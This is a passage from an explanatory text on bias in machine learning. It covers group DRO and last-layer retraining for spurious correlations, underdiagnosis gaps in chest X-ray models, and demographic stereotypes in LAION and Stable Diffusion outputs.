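In these pictures, the odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for women as for men, much as the odds of abuse were 13.5 times as high for comments with the identity word. A network can therefore use signs of gender, such as make-up or a beard, as evidence about hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues found that a network trained in the usual way classified 94.8% of test pictures correctly, but its accuracy on its worst group, blond men, was only 41.1% (its "worst-group accuracy"). Blond men make up less than 1% of the pictures, so these mistakes barely lower the average.

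### Training for the worst group

One repair changes the target of training. In group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, the developer first divides the training examples into groups, such as the four above. For a model with settings θ, let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g, where the loss is the number that training uses to score mistakes. Instead of minimising the average loss, group DRO looks for

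the θ that minimises max_g L_g(θ)

which is the smallest possible value of the largest group loss. In the earlier example of groups A and B, group DRO would choose the model that did better on B, despite its higher average error. In practice, the procedure keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, so that the group has more influence on the next adjustment.

Sagawa and colleagues trained the network with group DRO, but at first this did not improve its accuracy on blond men, and worst-group accuracy was again 41.1%. The network was large enough to memorise the training set, including all 1,387 blond men, so the loss was close to zero for every group and group DRO had no worst group to improve. The network still had not learned to recognise blond men outside the training set.

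The method worked once they prevented the network from memorising its training data. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% and average accuracy was 93.5%. With early stopping, the figures were 88.3% and 91.8%. The same restrictions made standard training less accurate for blond men, at 37.8% with the penalty and 25.0% with early stopping. A network that can't memorise everything has to make some mistakes in training, and standard training concentrates them in the smallest group.

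Reweighting is simpler than group DRO. The developer weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so a picture of a blond man counts about 52 times as much as one of a woman who isn't blond. Training then minimises the average of the four group losses, whereas group DRO minimises the largest. Memorisation weakens reweighting too, because multiplying a loss of almost zero by 52 still gives almost zero. With careful tuning, though, reweighting can compete with more elaborate methods.

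### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network processes a picture in layers, and the last layer combines the features that the earlier ones have extracted. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that even when a network makes biased predictions, the earlier layers have often extracted the right features, but the last layer gives too much weight to misleading ones.

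They tested this with artificial pictures of land birds and water birds, 95% of which had a matching background in the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. It rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, nearly matching a network trained without the correlation (94.7%). Even a network trained with no mismatched pictures improved from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds had overridden what they learned.

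The repair retrains only the last layer, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, preferably ones the network has not already trained on. This takes minutes. Like the repair that Bolukbasi and colleagues made to word embeddings, it leaves the unwanted information in place, but it directly changes how the classifier decides. Someone who uses only that classifier may therefore not mind what remains in the earlier layers, though anyone who reuses those layers for another task should be concerned about it.

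Kirichenko and colleagues found limits to this argument in their own experiments. They could not recover the real feature well when it was complex, the misleading one was very simple and the two always occurred together. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers and got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

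### Results in 2026

The usual test for comment filters is CivilComments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) released the large set of online comments it derives from, along with crowd workers' notes on which identities each comment mentions. Researchers usually take eight identities, including LGBTQ, Muslim and Black, and divide the comments that mention each one into toxic and harmless, which makes 16 groups.

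*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares many methods on both datasets. The table shows the accuracy of a selection of them, in per cent. The paper's own method, in the last row, weights each training example individually. An example gets more weight if it resembles examples with the same label in a small reference set that favours the rare groups.

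| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.7 | 94.9 | 58.6 | 92.1 |
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 92.6 | 69.0 | 89.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7 | 90.6 | 58.0 | 92.0 |
| Jo and colleagues' reweighting | 90.4 | 91.2 | 71.0 | 89.9 |

On CelebA, group DRO raises accuracy for the worst group by more than 40 points and lowers average accuracy by about two, a tradeoff most people would accept. CivilComments is much harder. Group DRO's accuracy for the worst group is still about 21 points below its average, and last-layer retraining doesn't help at all. The row for last-layer retraining is somewhat unfair to the method, because the version tested reuses the training data, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that this works clearly worse than using fresh examples.

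Part of the difficulty with comments may be the labels. In Sap and colleagues' study, two raters agreed only 76% of the time about whether a tweet could offend anyone, and no filter can match labels that people would not reproduce. Hair colour is less open to dispute, although CelebA has some wrong labels too.

CelebA also makes these methods look better than they are, because its smallest group has 1,387 examples, which is a lot for a smallest group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cut the hair-colour task down to 800 training pictures, with only eight in the smallest group. In the version where blond men and non-blond women were equally rare, worst-group accuracy was 38.2% before any repair, 39.4% after group DRO and 35.8% after last-layer retraining. Group DRO therefore got only two more pictures right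 out of the 165 in the smallest test group.

The study tested both methods under unfavourable conditions. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network they had already trained, instead of using it from the start. They retrained the last layer on 32 pictures that the network had already memorised, which left almost no error to learn from. They also chose settings using validation data with only two pictures from each of the smallest groups, so the choice was close to chance. But a developer with very little data might face the same constraints.

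The most consistent method in their study generates altered pictures that change the network's answer. A teacher then identifies those in which the hair colour has not really changed, and the developer adds them to the training set with the correct label. In a second version of the task, where only blond men were rare, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.6% to 67.9%. Like Dixon and colleagues' method, it supplies counterexamples that the data lack. Bender helped to develop it. The teacher in this test was a network trained on balanced data, which a developer with eight pictures of blond men would not have, so a human expert would have to do the teaching.

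### The need to know who belongs to which group

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, while last-layer retraining needs group labels only for a smaller set. A website seldom knows which of its users are gay or which speak African American English, and it may have good reasons not to ask. Even when groups are defined by the words in a comment, somebody has to decide which identities to list.

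Group DRO's formula includes only the listed groups, so nothing in training protects a group that is missing from the list. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that leaving out a group can make it worse off than under standard training. The paper also tests group DRO on CivilComments when the developer knows about only one identity but the test covers all of them. Worst-group accuracy was 66.7% when the known identity was Black and 62.9% when it was LGBTQ.

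Some methods try to find the neglected examples without group labels. One, Just Train Twice, trains a model, then trains another that gives extra weight to the examples the first got wrong. Its developers still used group labels to choose its settings. Gourabathina and colleagues report that its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.1% when group labels guided that choice but 48.3% when they did not, lower than standard training in the same comparison (57.6%). On CivilComments, it fell from 69.3% to 51.0%. The figures with group labels come from earlier work, so differences in set-up may explain part of the drop.

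Gourabathina and colleagues' method was much less sensitive to the absence of group labels. It finds features shared by the examples for which a trained model gives the correct label a low probability, and corrects the last layer only along those features. Without group labels, it reached 82.8% on CelebA and 71.6% on CivilComments, within about two points of its results with labels. If other researchers can replicate this, the need for group labels will be a smaller obstacle than it was for group DRO.

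Automatic labelling has been less successful. Delzer and Bender tried to recover the groups by sorting pictures according to which parts had influenced the network's decision. This worked for artificial pictures of coloured squares. On the hair-colour task, the method often grouped pictures by background colour instead of gender and produced no usable labels.

Wrong labels are a further problem for all methods that search for a model's mistakes, because a correct prediction looks like a mistake when the label is wrong. Group DRO has a similar weakness even though it is given the group labels. When Jo and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the training labels in CelebA, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 66.9%. The accuracy of their own method fell only from 90.4% to 87.6%, but it relies on a reference set with correct labels. A reference set of tweets in African American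 English rated by the same kind of crowd workers would have the same bias as the training data, so it would not solve the problem Sap and colleagues found.

### Whether current filters still make the mistake

The 2026 results show that the problem persists in standard training, but they are a poor guide to the filters companies use now, because Gourabathina and colleagues' comment classifiers are based on BERT, a language model from 2018. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments also does not distinguish flagging harmless comments, the error that Dixon and colleagues described, from missing abusive ones.

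The examples from products are old or hard to date. Sap and colleagues reported toxicity scores from Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless equivalent in African American English, scored 95%. An undated TensorFlow tutorial on repairing such filters lists scores of 0.51 for "I am a lesbian" and 0.2 for "I am a man".

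Large language models have learned from far more harmless text about gay people than the Wikipedia filter had, so they are less likely to mistake "I am gay" for abuse. Dialect is a more plausible weakness, because a filter built on such a model could inherit the associations with African American English that Hofmann and colleagues found. Dixon and colleagues' template test would be an easy way to check a current filter, but testers would need to write new sentences, because the original ones have been public for years and may be in the training data.

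## Chest X-ray models that take shortcuts through patient demographics

A model can predict from a chest X-ray whether the patient is probably Black. It could then treat race as evidence about disease, much as the Wikipedia filter treated "gay" as evidence of abuse. Models also miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. Whether a demographic shortcut causes this gap is much less certain, because differences in age, illness, labelling and the way hospitals take X-rays can also produce it.

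### Who the models wrongly call healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three public collections of X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also trained on all three together, a total of 707,626 images. Each network gave every X-ray a score for a list of diseases and for one further label, "no finding", which means that none of the diseases is present. The researchers then compared groups of patients by

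underdiagnosis rate = diseased X-rays that the model labels "no finding" / all diseased X-rays

They chose this error because a hospital might use such software to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and if it labelled a sick patient healthy, that patient would go to the back of the queue.

In the Boston data, the only collection with data on race and insurance, the rate of missed disease was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. The rate was often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, which suggests the models were biased towards classifying these patients as healthy rather than just less accurate for them.

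The NIH data showed a different pattern, with illness missed most often in men and patients over 80. The over-80s result comes from a very small test group, and the NIH hospital admits only people whose illness its scientists are studying, so this exception is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals.

The labels are a bigger problem. Software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, so if a radiologist overlooked a disease, a model that also overlooks it is scored as correct. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that doctors already underdiagnose some of the same groups. They think the disparities probably originate in the data, but they did not test this. If they are right, the true gaps could be wider than those they measured.

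### What a gap between groups can mean

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined how far differences between patient groups explained the gaps in two of the same collections. Black patients in the Boston data were two to five years younger on average than white and Asian patients. Pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) appeared in 16% of Black patients' X-rays, compared with 27% of white patients'. The researchers resampled the test set so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and similar rates of disease. The table gives the percentage of errors before and after this adjustment.

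| Error | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased X-ray labelled "no finding", Boston | 19 | 25 | 20 | 21 |
| Diseased X-ray labelled "no finding", Stanford | 20 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Pleural effusion missed, Boston | 16 | 21 | 15 | 20 |
| Pleural effusion missed, Stanford | 23 | 29 | 22 | 28 |

Adjusting for age and illness removed nearly all of the gap in the "no finding" label but left the gap in missed effusions unchanged. These two factors therefore explain much of the best-known result, but not every disparity.

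A model can miss more disease in one racial group than in another because the groups differ in age, even if race plays no part in its decisions. Suppose it misses 30% of disease in younger patients and 15% in older ones, whatever their race. If 20% of the sick patients in group A are young, it misses 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 15, or 18%, of that group's disease. If half of the sick patients in group B are young, it misses 22.5%.

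Age explains the gap but does not excuse it. Before the adjustment, the model missed a quarter of the sick Black patients in Boston, and knowing that age was the cause would not help them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore argue that hospitals should want equal underdiagnosis rates even where disease is less common in one group.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, object more generally to reading performance gaps between groups as unfairness. If disease is more common or harder to see in one group, even the best possible model will usually have different error rates for different groups. They recommend stating the assumed cause of the difference, then weighting the test data to compare similar patients. Glocker and colleagues did much the same when they redrew their test set.

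Such weighting cannot correct for patients the hospital never X-rayed unless the researcher knows why they are missing. Suppose uninsured people have an X-ray only when they are very ill. The data will lack their mild cases, and since severe disease is easier to see, a model could appear highly accurate for uninsured people and still miss most of their early disease.

A model's errors can also depend on how the X-ray was taken. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 X-rays from Stanford. A program then sorted the test images into 15 clusters, using the images' features and the model's predictions. The clusters differed much more in beam direction and the presence of tubes or other devices than in race or sex. A heart looks larger when the beam enters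 from the front, as it usually does with the portable machines used for patients in bed. If one group has more of its X-rays taken in bed, its error rate may differ for that reason alone.

Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across recorded groups such as age, race and accompanying disease. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the usual checks miss large disparities. But the worst cluster consists mostly of images in which the model had predicted an enlarged heart. The program sorted images partly by those predictions, so it was likely to group many false alarms together. Without that cluster, accuracy ranges from 76% to 92%, a spread hardly wider than for the recorded groups.

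Their results by race also suggest that models don't always miss more disease in Black patients, and that the direction of a racial gap can depend on the disease. The model found 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% in patients overall, and it gave Black patients more false alarms.

### Race in the image and in the diagnosis

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believed nobody could do. On chest X-rays, the networks achieved an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals whose images they had not trained on. The AUC is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random person outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

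The researchers could not find out what the networks were detecting. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing information about bone density made little difference. A ninth of the image was usually enough, and the networks still did better than chance when the researchers shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks predicted race much less well from ultrasound videos of the heart than from chest X-rays. The networks appeared to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

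To test whether a disease model has picked up race, researchers usually freeze its features and train a new last layer to predict race from them. Glocker and colleagues object that accurate predictions show only that the features contain information about race, which the original last layer may ignore when it makes the diagnosis. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining also relies on the fact that a last layer can ignore information in the features.

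In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that models actually use demographic information. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, combining four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points. Models whose features revealed more about patients' demographics also had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. For "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. For pleural effusion, it was 0.71 for race.

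We would expect this result if models were using demographic shortcuts. But a training setting could make a model better at detecting age and also make its performance less even across age groups, without either change causing the other. Age is also the least convincing example of a shortcut, because it affects which diseases people have and how their chests look.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against the shortcut explanation. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The researchers took the features of six such models, subtracted whatever a linear formula could predict from a patient's race, and retrained a simple disease classifier on the rest. The original features distinguished Black from white patients with an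 average AUC of 0.83, yet removing race lowered the AUC for disease by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure, which was harder to predict from the features, lowered it by 0.018. Removing race left the difference in AUC between racial groups at about 0.07.

These results are good evidence that race adds little to the overall accuracy of such classifiers, but weaker evidence about fairness. The subtraction shifts everyone in a racial group by the same amount, so a given classifier would still rank the patients within each group in the same order. A group's AUC depends only on that ranking. A shortcut that lowered every Black patient's disease score would therefore barely affect the AUC for Black patients, though it would cause more missed diagnoses at a fixed threshold. The subtraction was also incomplete, since a more flexible network could still identify race from what remained, with an AUC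 of 0.91.

### How wrong labels harm one group

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could only suspect that the labels were worse for some groups. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) describe an experiment that deliberately created such label bias. They used 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and a way of splitting its patients into two groups, such as chest X-rays split by sex. In one of the two groups, they relabelled a random 25% of the diseased images as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested them all on correct labels.

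The damage depended on subgroup separability, which is how easily a model could tell the two groups apart. This was measured by the AUC of a separate classifier trained to identify the group. Where that AUC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy in the mislabelled group fell further as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

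The reason is that a model's estimate for an image x is an average over the groups the patient might belong to:

P(disease given x) = sum over groups a of P(disease given x and a) × P(a given x)

Suppose that two groups of patients are the same size, and that in each group 60% of people whose X-rays show a certain faint shadow are ill. Group A's labels are all correct, so 60% of its images with the shadow are labelled as diseased. In group B, a quarter of the ill patients are wrongly labelled healthy, so only 45% are labelled as diseased. A model that can't distinguish the groups learns the average, 52.5%. With a threshold of 50%, it flags everyone with the shadow, because group A's correct labels offset the errors in group B's. A model that can distinguish the groups learns 60% for A and 45% for B, so it flags everyone with the shadow in A and nobody in B.

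Chest X-ray models are unusually likely to take shortcuts through patient demographics. A classifier identified age, race and sex from chest X-rays with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99, compared with 0.64 for sex from photographs of the retina.

Because the researchers changed only the labels, this is much stronger evidence of a cause than any comparison between hospital groups. It does not show how many real labels are wrong, or which patients are affected. Real mistakes are also unlikely to be random, since radiologists presumably miss faint disease more often than obvious disease.

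### Corrections that fail at another hospital

Yang and colleagues also tested ways of closing the gaps. Some methods, such as group DRO, gave more weight to small groups or those on which the model performed poorly. Others trained a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's features, and penalised the model when it succeeded. Several methods greatly reduced the gaps in the Boston data with little loss of overall accuracy, but the reliability of the fairer models' probability estimates often differed more between groups.

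The improvements did not reliably carry over to X-rays from elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps on the other collections. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were associated with smaller gaps elsewhere, but only weakly. One model trained on the Stanford data had almost no gap between men and women there, but in Boston its rate of calling sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men.

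Models chosen because their features encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. That fits the shortcut explanation, because a link between race and disease at one hospital may be absent or reversed at another.

However, removing demographic information doesn't always improve a model. Jones and Glocker prove that if future patients and labels follow the same pattern as the training data, a model that discards group information an ordinary model would have used also loses information useful for predicting the labels. Removal can help only when the training data contain a bias that is absent from the data used to evaluate the model. In their tests on unbiased data, removal helped the disadvantaged group when images clearly revealed group membership, and made results worse for both groups when they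 did not.

A hospital that buys a "fair" model therefore needs to test it on its own patients. According to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require developers to test such models on outside data.

### When more patients from a group help

When a model performs poorly for a group, the usual advice is to add more of that group's members to the training data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* by varying a group's share of a fixed amount of data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. In the main experiments, they trained each model on a random sample of all patients, then retrained its last layer on the different mixtures.

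A model trained to detect pleural effusions in the Boston X-rays did equally well on older patients whether the retraining data contained only older patients or none. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the retraining data had none from that source. None of the usual explanations reliably predicted which groups would benefit: a group's rarity in the original data, the model's initial accuracy on it, or the balance of sick and healthy patients within it.

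Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents the same diagnosis differently for different groups. Their simplest example is a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. A network trained on red digits can also sort green ones, because colour has no bearing on the answer, but one trained only on digits below five has no basis for classifying 7 as odd.

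They measure the difference with the total variation distance, ε, which is 0 when two groups with the same diagnosis have identical features and 1 when their features do not overlap. If two versions of the last layer learn from different mixtures of patients, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

where both changes are sizes without a sign. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, no change in the mixture can move the group's accuracy by more than four percentage points. In Rolf and colleagues' formula for group error, this resembles a group that learns nearly as much from other people's data as from its own.

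This measure differs from Jones and Glocker's separability. A classifier can be trained to detect race from an X-ray, but a disease model may still represent fluid around the lungs similarly for Black and white patients. Adding more Black patients to the training data would then do little to improve accuracy, though mislabelling their X-rays could still do harm.

The same rule held for two radiology foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Balancing the retraining data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average accuracy across groups by about three percentage points. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to collect more kinds of X-ray than to include equal numbers of men and women.

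Alloula and colleagues warn that developers could misuse that advice to justify not paying for data from marginalised groups. The main experiments began with models already trained on data from some patients in every group. The researchers also used coarse categories such as white and non-white, so models might still need more data from smaller ethnic groups within them. When the researchers trained models from scratch, leaving out a group had larger effects, though the groups with the most distinctive features still suffered most.

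### Foundation models compared with radiologists

Some newer models learn by matching X-rays with radiologists' written reports, without any disease labels. They can still learn a similar bias, because a report that overlooks a disease can mislead a model as much as a wrong label can. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found that another early foundation model for chest X-rays separated patients by sex and race more clearly than a model trained for specific diseases did.

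*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero, a vision-language foundation model, with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. The model was at least as accurate as the radiologists on three conditions, but the rate at which it missed disease differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. The model and the radiologists read the same images and were scored against labels that radiologists had assigned by hand, so differences between patients are less likely to explain the result than in most of the earlier studies. However, the sample is small. Only about 5% of the X-rays in the whole Stanford collection are of Black patients, so if the test set is typical, the comparison by race includes only a few dozen of their X-rays.

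On a much larger Spanish collection, the rate of missed findings differed between men and women by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. Between adults under 40 and those over 80, it differed by more than 20 points for 45 of them. CheXzero had smaller gaps than an ordinary disease model on X-rays from the Boston hospital whose reports it had learned from, but generally larger gaps on X-rays from elsewhere. Learning from reports therefore did not ensure that fairness at one hospital carried over to others. These are research models, and the results may not apply to the products hospitals use.

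### Patients missing from the data

Most of the harm here is poorer care. A sick patient whom the software labels healthy may wait longer for treatment, and that delay is an allocative harm if the software sets the order of the queue. None of these studies followed patients, so they measured the errors but not whether those errors delayed treatment.

The representational harm is that some populations are missing from the data used to automate medicine. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) cites a review of articles published between 2015 and 2019, which found that the American data for medical imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 states contributed none. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) raises a similar concern about former miners in Southern Africa, whom doctors need to screen for both tuberculosis and silicosis, a lung disease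 caused by inhaling dust. It argues that imported systems predictably do worse when patients and diseases differ from those in their training data.

Alloula and colleagues' results suggest that a model may sometimes work well for groups missing from its training data. But nobody can confirm this without testing the model on X-rays from those groups, and developers seldom publish results even for the groups they do have. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI medical devices in which fewer than 19% reported on age groups, fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity and fewer than 1% on patients' socioeconomic circumstances.

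## Image generators trained on web photographs

When someone asks an image generator for "an engineer", it has to draw a person with an apparent sex, age and skin colour, though the request specifies none of these. Generators learn such details from captioned photographs on the web. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained its early versions on LAION, a public collection of these photographs and captions, so researchers can compare the training images with the generated ones.

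To train this kind of model, developers add random noise to a photograph and have a neural network predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Once trained, the network can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture forms. A second network, the text encoder, turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide each step. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so researchers measure bias by generating hundreds of pictures from one prompt and counting who appears.

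### What auditors found in LAION

The first large version, LAION-400M, appeared in 2021 with 414 million pictures from web pages. Each was paired with its alt text, the description a page supplies for people who can't see the picture. The dataset's makers used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to convert each picture and its text into comparable lists of numbers, and kept only the pairs whose lists were similar enough.

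Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, reported that searching the collection for ordinary words such as "Nigerian" or "aunty" brought up images from pornographic websites. The search tool also ran on CLIP, and its ranking might have caused these results, so they counted entries directly. Of 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, 34% had at least one of seven words suggesting pornography in the caption or web address. The share was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun". These percentages are rough because one of the seven words was "hot", which would also have matched "photo" and "hotel" if the program matched parts of words.

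*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) gave the first full count of the people in the dataset, using automatic classifiers to label about 200 million of them. The classifiers labelled about 42% as male and 35% as female. They gave no race for more than half, and labelled about 28% of all the people as white, roughly four times as many as the next largest racial group, Black people.

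Girrbach and colleagues also looked at pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words about crime. Compared with their share of the whole collection, people who looked Middle Eastern were about three times as common in these pictures and Black people about 1.5 times as common, while white people were about a fifth less common. The count doesn't separate suspects from victims or police officers, so it doesn't measure how often captions accuse each group of crime. The race labels are also uncertain, since two human annotators agreed with each other barely more often than they agreed with the classifier.

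### Occupations in early generators

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. By their measure, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% of those in the United States. All the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants were women. Most of the chefs were white and most of the cooks were not, although white people make up a larger share of cooks than of chefs in the real workforce.

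The measure assigned each picture to the group whose photographs it most resembled according to CLIP. CLIP is itself biased, and its match may depend on an office in the picture as well as a face, so the 99% figure is less exact than it looks.

Adding words to the prompt often failed to correct a stereotype. "A poor person" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a white poor person" still mostly produced dark-skinned faces, with some features associated with white people, such as blue eyes. A request for an African man and his mansion produced a simple hut or a broken building. Photographs of rich Africans outside grand houses do exist on the web, and Bianchi and colleagues found one with Google's image search.

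*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, covered 146 occupations and three generators. It counted how often automatic captions of the pictures mentioned a woman or a man, rather than classifying faces. Women made up 38% of the gendered mentions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for OpenAI's DALL·E 2. According to American employment figures, women held 47% of the same jobs.

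### How a model can exaggerate its data

These comparisons show that the output was more skewed than the workforce. That does not establish bias amplification of the kind suspected in PULSE, because the training photographs may have been just as skewed as the output. The usual measure of amplification comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied models that label pictures. For an activity such as cooking, let

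b = pictures of women cooking / pictures of women or men cooking

For each activity, amplification is women's share in the model's answers minus their share in the training data. For activities that mostly show men, the calculation uses men's share instead. The final score is the average over all activities.

In the training data, 67% of the people cooking were women. Of the people the trained model identified as cooking in new pictures, it labeled 84% as women, an amplification of 17 percentage points. The average amplification across 212 activities was only 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. For activities in which one gender already made up at least 70% of the people, the average was 7.2 points.

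Suppose a model has learned only that two thirds of people pictured cooking are women, and it must give one best guess for each picture. If it says "woman" every time, it is right in 67% of cases. If it says "woman" for a random two thirds of the pictures and "man" for the rest, it is right in

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

or about 56% of cases. Training for accuracy therefore favours the first strategy, which turns a share of 67% into 100%. Zhao and colleagues' model could also see the person in the picture, which is presumably why it stopped at 84%.

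Their repair adjusted the model's answers over the whole test set so that the balance of men and women for each activity moved towards the balance in the training data. This cut average amplification for activities by about 40% with almost no loss of accuracy. But because the repair aimed to match the skew in the training data, even a perfect repair would have left women as two thirds of the cooks in the model's answers.

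Image generators produce a range of pictures, so they could reproduce the proportions in their training data. The best-guess explanation therefore does not apply directly to them.

### Captions that differ from prompts

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for the source of the apparent exaggeration in Stable Diffusion. They generated pictures for 62 occupations with four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with LAION pictures whose captions named the same occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, their measure is

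amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of engineers in the training data and 10% in the output, so the gap from an even split grew from 25 to 40 points, an increase of 15. The average increase across all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Of the captions for female mechanics, 68% mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. Women appeared in 40% of the training pictures of engineers whose captions mentioned gender, but in only 10% of those whose captions didn't. The prompt didn't mention gender either, so the second group is the fairer comparison, and the generator also showed women in 10% of its pictures of engineers.

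Seshadri and colleagues matched captions to prompts in two ways, by dropping captions that mentioned gender and by choosing the captions worded most like the prompt.

| Training captions used in the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar and without gender words | 4.35 |

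About a third of the apparent amplification therefore remained after matching. The remainder ranged from 1.1 points for the prompt above to 8.7 points for "A portrait photo of an engineer" and its equivalents, and chance could explain it for two of the four prompts. A further test used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification because some captions specify gender, as in "female mechanic". For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

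This finding convincingly corrects the claim that the model greatly exaggerates the imbalance in its data, but the output is no fairer, and someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten. If anything, the finding strengthens the case against the data, since the generator seems mostly to have learned what pictures captioned only "engineer" look like. It also suggests rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use, which Seshadri and colleagues recommend trying.

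Girrbach and colleagues later found evidence of a close link between gender skews in the training data and in the generated images. For each of a large set of words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared women's share of the matching LAION pictures with women's share of the pictures that Stable Diffusion drew. A linear fit based on the LAION shares accounted for about 64% of the variation in the Stable Diffusion shares. The generator could still be amplifying the skews, since doubling every one of them would also fit a straight line. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions connected these words with people who weren't white.

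Stable Diffusion 1.4 also depends on data outside LAION, because it uses CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI trained on a private collection of captioned pictures. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral, feminine and masculine versions of the same prompts and concluded that gender bias begins in the text encoder's output, before any image is generated. Part of the bias could therefore come from data that no outside researcher has seen.

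### Correcting the output after training

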